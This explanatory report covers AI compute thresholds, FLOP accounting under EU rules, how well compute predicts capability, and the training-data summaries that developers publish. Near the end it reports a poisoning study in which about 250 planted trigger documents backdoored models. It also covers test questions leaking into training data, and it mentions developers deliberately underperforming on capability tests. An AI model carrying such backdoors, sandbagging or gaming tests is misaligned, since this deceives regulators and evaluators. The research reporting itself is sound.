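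The difference between the definitions can be very large in reinforcement learning, where a model must produce attempts before it can learn from them. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that producing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11. Counting only the training would leave out more than 99% of the computation. They would count both, because the moves depended on the program's state at the time and would have been of little use for training another program. Language models are still far from this extreme, but the share is growing. By one estimate they cite, training after pretraining took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025.

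The Commission also counts the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic data for training, unless the data are publicly accessible. Rejected text counts too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the computation for all 100. For Llama 3, Meta typically generated between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest.

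Erben and colleagues had recommended not counting the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. They argued that such data resembles text written by people, that it is hard to tell from a dataset which model produced what, and that companies that generate data themselves should not be treated differently from companies that buy it. But they acknowledged that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the Commission followed the recitals.

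The Commission leaves out several other kinds of computation:

- tests of the model, including red-teaming
- the training of reward models, which score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning
- repeated calculations that save memory
- experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learn from them
- the training of a "teacher" in distillation, a technique in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model

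Its guidelines do not mention rollbacks like those in the K2-Horizon run, the longest of which discarded about 1% of the main pretraining stage. A developer could reasonably exclude the discarded training from the count, since the finished model does not contain the changes it made. A total based on GPU-hours would include it unless the developer subtracted it.

Because of the exclusion for teacher models, similar training can count in one project and not in another. The K2 Team merged its five specialised copies, and the Commission counts the training of every model that goes into a merger. DeepSeek instead trained V4 to imitate its specialist models, so it could treat them as teachers and leave out their training.

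The first principle that Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* is to count everything a developer spends on making a model, including abandoned versions, teacher models and data preparation. They argue that developers will otherwise move computation into whichever activities are exempt. They would leave out open models and datasets that a developer gets free from others, because the compute behind them is often impossible to trace. But they suggest that regulators still count any that the developer itself released recently, for example in the previous six months. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model and then exclude what it spent on making it.

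A count this broad is hard to apply because a company's research usually contributes to more than one model. Casper and colleagues accept that it will sometimes be unclear which model an activity belongs to. Erben and colleagues would leave out abandoned experiments because they see such experiments as adding more to the field's general knowledge than to any one model.

The two groups also disagree about whether to count compute used for safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a compute threshold does not discourage it. They would require developers to justify each exemption in a form that others could audit. Erben and colleagues warn against exemptions based on purpose, because safety techniques can also make a model more capable. Under the Commission's rules, purpose makes no difference.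 Red-teaming is exempt as a form of testing, but training a model to refuse requests counts because it changes the parameters.

When one company modifies another's model, the modifier counts only its own training compute and compares it with a third of the original model's. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the original run took 10^26 FLOP, a modifier that couldn't determine this would therefore face a tenth of the limit that would otherwise apply.

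### How the rules change one model's total

Suppose a company builds a model with 80 billion active parameters and pretrains it on 15 trillion tokens. One trillion of those tokens are private text generated by the company's own larger model, which has 300 billion parameters, all active. The company also abandons several trial versions.

| Computation | FLOP | Counted by the Commission | Counted by Casper and colleagues |
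|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.7 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Generating the private text (2 FLOP per parameter per token) | 0.6 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Training the larger model on 5 trillion tokens | 9.0 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| Abandoned trial versions | 1.0 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| Total | 18.5 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 18.5 × 10^24 |

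Under the Commission's rules, the model is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the company does not have to notify anyone. The larger model is also below the threshold, at 9.0 × 10^24. Under the broader rules, the total is 1.85 × 10^25, nearly twice the threshold. If the larger model had been an open model from another company, Casper and colleagues would leave out its training, and their total would fall to 9.5 × 10^24.

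The broader count isn't necessarily better for the EU's threshold, because Casper and colleagues did not write their principles for any particular law, and a legislature that adopted them might want a higher threshold to cover the same models. But the narrower count gives a company a reason to do more of its work in a separate teacher model. Even under the Commission's rules, the company in this example could be over the threshold without knowing it, since with a 30% margin on an estimate of 8.5 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 1.1 × 10^25.

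### What DeepSeek-V3's training figure leaves out

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H800 chips. Assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it put the cost at about $5.6 million. DeepSeek stated that this figure covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries, because it priced only chip time. Many readers still took it to be the full cost of developing the model.

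Casper and colleagues point out that V3 had learned partly by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The training of R1 was another large omission from the V3 figure, and DeepSeek had not yet published what it cost. Casper and colleagues consider the V3 figure misleadingly low and use it as an example of what narrow accounting rules would encourage.

A developer that followed the Commission's rules for counting compute could make most of the same omissions. It could leave out the teacher's training and the earlier experiments, but it would have to count the compute used to generate any private synthetic data. The V3 figure can still be usefully compared with similar figures. For example, Meta listed about 11 times as many GPU-hours for training Llama 3.1 405B. Neither figure shows how much compute the company used for experiments before the final run.

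A developer's choice of data can also make cost and compute diverge. Paying people to write training examples is expensive but takes almost no computation. A model can generate examples cheaply, though this takes a lot of computation. Casper and colleagues therefore propose separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that a developer cannot avoid both by switching from one kind of data to the other.

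They also want developers to submit an itemised account explaining each estimate and exclusion. The EU's notification rule requires a total and a description of the method, but no such breakdown. An official who had the five separate figures from the hypothetical example could apply either set of rules. The total alone, 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would not show that the company had also trained a larger model to help produce this one.

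## What a compute figure says about risk

A regulator who receives a compute estimate before training starts has no model to test yet. People who favour compute as an early sign of risk argue that training with more compute reduces a model's prediction errors, that smaller errors usually mean greater ability, and that a more able model can do more harm. Researchers have good evidence that compute reduces error. The links from error to ability and from ability to harm are weaker, and newer training methods have weakened them further.

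### From compute to capability

Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error, called loss, falls as developers add compute, parameters and data. Researchers measure loss on text that they kept out of training. The curve is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by roughly the same percentage. OpenAI used such a curve to forecast GPT-4's final loss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) distinguishes loss from capability, meaning the tasks a model can complete in practice. According to the paper, capability rises less smoothly with compute, and sometimes in surprising leaps.

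To compare capability across many models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. The group came from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They related a model's place on the scale to its training compute with this formula:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the model's capability score and F is its training compute in FLOP. The slope, k, is the number of points the score rises each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The last term, b, represents the quality of the developer's algorithms and data, so improving either raises the score for the same compute.

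Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family the same way. The average was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points. The first version of GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. A tenfold increase in compute with no other improvement would therefore cover a little over a third of that gap.

Each further gain of 0.39 points requires ten times as much compute as the one before, and few developers can pay for many of them. Pistillo and colleagues count this in favour of compute thresholds, since a high threshold covers the richest developers and exempts small companies and university researchers. A developer can also estimate its compute before training, and others can check the figure afterwards. Erben and colleagues considered compute the best proxy available before deployment because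 the alternatives did worse on these practical points.

### How well compute predicts test scores

Compute predicts capability best among models that share a training recipe. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They measured capability as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Differences in compute explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after the researchers adjusted for how each developer had divided its compute between model size and data. The analysis used only 30 data points, and the researchers inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks.

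The relationship is much weaker across the whole industry. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, or 45% among the major developers. Most of the rest came from differences between companies and between individual models. Even within one company, after allowing for release dates, the least efficient tenth of models would have needed at least 41 times as much compute to match the most efficient tenth.

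Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but calculated that figure differently. They took the top-scoring model at the start and end of the period they studied and split its score into parts due to compute, release date, company and the model itself. Compute's share rose from 77% for a Llama model to 88% for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with nearly 5,000 times as much compute. So scale largely explains why the best models of 2025 beat those of 2023.

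Compute may not correctly rank the leading models of a given year. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, well above GPT-4.5's 2.09, although OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

Compute may be a better guide to how good a model could become than to how good it is now. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best scores models reach after fine-tuning and similar work rise steadily with pretraining compute. Straight after pretraining, however, a model often scores lower than one from another family that used less compute. A regulator can therefore use compute as a rough ceiling on capability when choosing which models to examine closely, but not to predict what the examination will find.

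### Which dangerous skills a model has

Prediction error is an average over all kinds of text, so a lower figure does not show whether a model has improved at chemistry, hacking or translation. General benchmarks have a similar limit. Compute also predicts a skill less well when some developers train specifically for it. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on hard mathematics problems, the gap in efficiency between models from the same company grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics. A developer could also target a dangerous skill, or train a model to avoid one.

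*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how political persuasion varies with compute. In three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models argued for positions on political issues, and the researchers recorded how far people's opinions moved. Ten times as much compute added 1.59 percentage points to the effect. Among open models that the researchers had fine-tuned identically, the increase was 1.83 points. Among models that companies had fine-tuned in their own ways, the estimate was 0.32 points, with a margin of error from −1.18 to 1.85, so there was no reliable relationship.

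Differences in later training mattered more than differences in compute. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points, more than the study would predict from a hundredfold increase in compute.

A compute threshold would have been a poor guide to how persuasive some of these models were. The study puts GPT-4.5 at about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP and Grok-3 at about 4.6 × 10^26, both above the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use, and GPT-4o below it at 3.8 × 10^25. All three figures are outside estimates. But the newer version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3.

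Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make a small model more persuasive. They had Llama 3.1 8B write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the person whichever reply a scoring model rated most persuasive. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The gain depended on the scoring model, however, which was itself a version of GPT-4o.

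Weapons knowledge and hacking skill may change with compute differently than persuasion does. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) compares Nova Premier with another Amazon model, Nova Pro. Premier scored 84% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and 66% on hazardous chemistry, 2 and 3 points higher than Pro. It also scored higher on cybersecurity knowledge, but Amazon found no change on practical hacking challenges. Because the paper compares two models rather than two amounts of compute, it doesn't measure how these abilities change with compute. It does show that greater knowledge of attacks can come without greater skill at carrying them out.

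### What 10^25 FLOP will buy in three years

The formula's last term, b, rises as developers improve their algorithms and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing by k and taking the exponential gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so each year developers needed about a sixth of the previous year's compute to reach the same capability.

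The most recent estimate Epoch AI has published is higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. He presents this as his own view rather than Epoch AI's.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, it falls a thousandfold in three years. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would then take 10^22 in December 2029, which is below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose model. By then, a developer that kept its runs just under 10^25 FLOP could build a model that would take nearly 10^28 FLOP with December 2026 methods.

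Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each capability level with the least training compute, and finds a much faster rate. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) imply a rate of only about 2.2 times a year for models of around 10^23 FLOP. The table applies several of these rates to a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today.

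| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 times | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 times | 9 × 10^23 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50 times | 8 × 10^19 |
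| MIRI | 60 times | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The estimates differ so much partly because developers often don't publish their training compute, and they rarely publish how much of it they used after pretraining. Mandatory reports could narrow the range if researchers were allowed to see them.

The higher rates may also overstate progress for small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements also help more at larger scales, some of the measured progress came from companies training ever larger models, and a developer that stayed below a fixed threshold would not get all of it. But these experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so it is very uncertain whether the result holds at 10^23.

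Better data, including text generated by larger models, is another likely source of the gains. A small model can catch up with a larger one by training on its output, although this distillation alone won't take it far beyond the larger model. Past data suggest that catching up can be quick. In data that Mertens and colleagues collected, the least compute that any major developer used to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when they included small developers.

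Whether the EU should therefore lower its threshold depends on what the threshold is for. To cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the Commission would have to keep lowering it, and would soon be regulating many small developers. But the AI Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year. A threshold that kept pace would rise 125-fold in three years, to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Erben and colleagues favour this approach, recommending a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Its drawback is that a model able to help someone make a pathogen could fall below the threshold as newer models overtake it, while remaining just as dangerous.

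### Reinforcement learning, distillation and use

A single total also counts every FLOP equally, which made more sense when nearly all of them went into pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with contributors from Google DeepMind, puts pretraining at 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers have since found that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can add far more capability for the same compute.

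The article's main example is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and the article argues that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. A developer could pretrain a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, add 10% for this kind of training and still be below the EU's threshold.

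Some of o1's improvement came from computation during use, since the model works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows the effect of training more clearly. Reinforcement learning with about a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

Early gains from reasoning training took little compute, but that may not last. Epoch AI estimates that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, fast enough that it could soon make up most of the total. Reinforcement learning alone would then push models over compute thresholds, though two models with the same total could still differ widely in ability, depending on how their developers divided the compute among stages of training.

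Distillation weakens the link between training compute and performance even more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, and took only 3% as much compute to train. The Commission does not count the teacher's compute toward the distilled model's total. A count of training compute also can't include what happens after release, such as a user giving the model a web browser or programming tools, or paying for it to work longer on each question.

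In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) asks what would happen to compute-based laws if such methods replaced larger pretraining runs. He wrote in January 2025, after reports that several leading companies had been disappointed by their latest large runs. He also cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, at a time when a leading model had already used around 15 trillion.

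Caputo argues that large pretraining runs have helped regulators because they need scarce chips and a lot of energy, and only a few well-known companies can manage them. If many more companies could reach the frontier by other routes, officials would no longer know whom to watch. He suggests also monitoring data, computation at the time of use, and new algorithms.

Companies have continued to do large training runs since then, as with DeepSeek's V4 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so officials can still identify the leading developers by their compute. Caputo's worry applies more to the companies just behind them, which can now get close to the frontier with much less compute.

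### Whether a threshold still works as a filter

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is the best-known case against compute thresholds. Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, asks whether a model's risks change at a particular amount of compute. She concludes that the thresholds then in use were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

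Hooker also pointed out that no model in use at the time met the criteria in President Biden's executive order, so the order dealt with imagined future models instead of existing harms. That point is now out of date, since GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 both passed 10^26 FLOP by the persuasion study's estimates. The study's results do, however, support her doubts about prediction. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter paper that draws on her essay, warns that thresholds could divert safety staff from near-term risks. It recommends thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Cohere develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in where any threshold is set.

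Pistillo and colleagues accept that compute does not track every risk and that better algorithms will make any fixed threshold outdated. They defend a threshold only as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a way to update it. They differ from Hooker mostly on how much harm a bad filter does. If crossing the threshold leads only to a notification and some tests, flagging a harmless model takes a little of its developer's time and money, but a dangerous model below the threshold may get no official attention at all. Algorithmic progress, distillation and reasoning training that uses little compute all make that second mistake more likely. In the EU, the Commission can partly remedy this by designating models below the threshold, provided that somebody notices them.

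Benchmarks could help officials identify highly capable models. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) call the prediction of capability from scaling laws "still elusive". They propose classifying models by a weighted combination of scores on tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. A model would count as highly capable if it matched a reference model, such as GPT-4o. Experts would revise the tests and the reference model every six months.

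Under this method, a low compute total would not exempt a small but well-trained model. Its developer might try to make it underperform on the tests on purpose, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest countermeasures. The tests they list measure general ability, so a high score would not show whether a model can help with a biological weapon. Officials would also have to wait until there is a model to test, whereas they can receive a compute estimate before training begins.

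## What training-data disclosures contain and reveal

Two models trained with the same compute can have very different skills because their developers chose different data. The EU and California both require developers to publish a description of their training data. Legislators wrote these rules mainly for copyright holders, consumers and people whose personal data may have gone into a model. Researchers have shown several ways that training affects a model's risks, but a developer can complete both disclosures without revealing most of the facts that matter for assessing those risks.

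### The Commission's template

Providers must publish the training-data summary on their own websites and alongside the model wherever they distribute it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and the reasons for it. The Commission wants copyright holders, and people whose personal data a company may have used, to be able to enforce their rights. It also hopes the summary can help businesses judge how diverse a model's data are and help researchers study the model's limitations and possible harms.

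In the first part of the form, the provider names itself and the model, gives the date the model reached the EU market, and identifies any existing model it modified. It then picks a size range for each type of data. The ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. These are too broad for an outsider to use in estimating training compute. Llama 3.1 405B, with 15.6 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's larger V4 model, with 33 trillion, would both fall in the top range. Open Future, a think tank that had drafted its own blueprint for the template, wanted exact figures for size and composition. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it called the final level of detail "watered down".

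The provider also describes the kinds of content and languages in the data and gives the date it last collected data. The second part of the form covers sources, and the required detail varies considerably by source.

| Source of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of data |
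| Private datasets from other third parties | Names, if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Material crawled from the web | Names, purposes and behaviour of the crawlers; collection period; kinds of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it trained on people's use of the model or of its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that generated it, if they are on the market; information about any others |
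| Other sources, such as scanned books or examples written by people | A description |

Licensed data needs the least detail because the rightsholders, as parties to the contracts, already know about them. The Commission also decided against requiring disclosure of the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. A company that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would not have to name any public text dataset smaller than 300 billion tokens, which is as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

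The domain list gives only names such as "example.com", not individual pages or works. Small companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a site that is not on the list, but providers can refuse.

In the third part, on data processing, the provider describes how it respects rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining and how it removes illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. The instructions exclude data choices made for other reasons, such as making the model more capable.

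The summary covers every stage of training but not material that the finished model retrieves during use. A provider that trains the model further on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form properly and demand corrections, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular book or photograph.

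### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems, including free ones, that were released since January 2022 and are publicly available to Californians. It has no exemption for small companies or open models, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses 12 topics:

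- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a range
- the types of data
- whether the data include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
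- when it collected them, and whether collection continues
- when it first used them
- whether it used synthetic data

California has no standard form, and developers do not have to list domains or name the models that generated their synthetic data. But they do have to explain why they processed their data, which the EU template requires only for opt-outs and illegal content.

OpenAI's disclosure under California's AB 2013 covers its systems together and sorts the data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. An illustrator might find a source and a range of dates in such a document, but could not learn from it whether a model was trained on a particular drawing. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, and Popular AI identifies the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely route for enforcement.

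### Grading the first summaries

The EU duty took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Both companies described their training data only briefly in the model cards. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* points out that these descriptions were far less detailed than the template requires.

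In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026) searched for all available public summaries of training content. They first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They did find four summaries from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the Act.

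An evaluator graded each document on 242 checks drawn from the template, such as whether the provider has given its name and whether it has given contact details. Each item earned 1 point if it was sufficient, half a point if it was partly sufficient and none if it was not, with more weight given to the more important items. Each check belongs to one of six criteria. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score.

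| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Most of the faults in the top four would be easy to fix. Hugging Face used the wrong field to name the model that generated its synthetic data, and SpeakLeash referred readers to separate papers for details of its public datasets. Microsoft left out whole sections and answered one question about data sources by stating that it follows the law on personal information.

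In a March 2026 Tech Policy Press article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz counted the four labelled summaries as passes and argued that if small teams could meet the standard, well-funded companies could too. That argument is persuasive about the work of filling in the form. But the four developers had less to lose by being open, since they don't compete at the frontier and some of them publish their data anyway.

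The scores also measure how well a developer completed the template, not how much a reader learns. Bria AI could score highly with a short document because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little. The evaluators judged correctness from the documents, without access to the training data. Only one evaluator graded independently, and the second then reviewed those scores with the first, so their lack of disagreement is weak evidence that the scores are reliable.

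### What the leading developers have published

The large companies began publishing summaries just before enforcement started on 2 August 2026. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the study's three authors work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August, according to its report *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by early December, 64 of which the lab had graded.

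Every leading developer that had published nothing in January has since published at least one summary. All the graded summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI received a C or C+ for transparency and between D+ and C for usefulness. The summary for DeepSeek's V4 received a D+ for both. The best grades still went to small developers such as the French company Pleias.

The tracker also lists 46 models that the Lab thinks need a summary and don't have one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and several Gemini models. The count is preliminary, and some of these models may not need a separate summary. The Commission allows one summary to cover several models if the content would be identical and it names them all.

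Comparing OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows what the middling grades mean in practice.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Latest data collected | 6 August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl; unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face |
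| Crawler and period | GPTBot; about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot; March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Most relevant domains | Categories, such as patent repositories and legal resources | Categories, such as technical documentation and mathematics sites |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6; other models, unnamed | Types of model only; some are unreleased Anthropic models |
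| Other sources | Examples written by professionals | Printed texts |

Neither company listed domain names, although the template requires them. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had identified the websites it crawled. Most providers also named Common Crawl without specifying the version. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages published in dated releases, so a reader who knows the version can look up which pages it contains.

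Some answers are still informative. OpenAI named the models that generated its synthetic data, so officials can see that earlier models contributed to the new one. Anthropic disclosed that it may train on data from its employees' use of internal-only models, so internal deployment can help train later models.

The form also leaves some questions unanswered. For example, OpenAI's crawled data goes back to about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, but its summary does not explain who collected the earliest data. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries.

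### Removing hazardous knowledge

A model is less likely to know how to make a pathogen if its developer removed the relevant documents before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of them, the researchers searched the data for keywords related to biological threats, then used a classifier, a small model trained to sort documents, to decide which flagged texts to remove. The models trained on the filtered data knew much less about the subject but did no worse on unrelated tests.

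The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, as someone might do after downloading an open model. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times longer than models protected by earlier methods applied after pretraining. But a filtered model could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt or found with a search tool. Filtering is therefore most useful for open models that people run without access to such information, and less useful for products that can search the web.

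Filtering seems to work less well against hacking skill. The Next Web reported in October 2026 (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*) that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored only 33%. One likely reason so much of the skill remained is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A disclosure of data filtering is therefore a reason to expect less of a dangerous skill, but only testing the model can show how much is left.

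### Planting documents

Someone outside a company can also tamper with a model by putting text online and waiting for the company to collect it as training data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, so the attack would get harder as datasets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

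Researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words. If the attack worked, the model behaved normally until the trigger appeared in a prompt, and then produced gibberish. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The planted text made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

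Gibberish is a nuisance, not a serious danger. The experiment did not establish whether so few documents could make a model the size of GPT-6 Astra do something more harmful, such as write insecure code. But it does show that a developer cannot rely on the amount of its data alone for protection.

### Test questions in the training data

Training data that includes a test's questions can also make the results misleading, because the model's score then partly reflects memory. Developers check for this by searching the training data for long strings of words from the test.

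A search for test questions in training data can easily fail if the questions have been reworded. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on reworded questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The model's MMLU score rose from about 55% to 86%, roughly level with GPT-4, and the usual search found no overlap.

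The researchers caused this overlap on purpose, so the gain is far larger than a developer would normally get by accident. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) covers a more typical case, testing models on new problems written to closely match a well-known school mathematics test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models did about as well on both sets. Overlap usually makes a model look more capable than it is, and on a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, it could make the model look safer.

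### Rewarding the written reasoning

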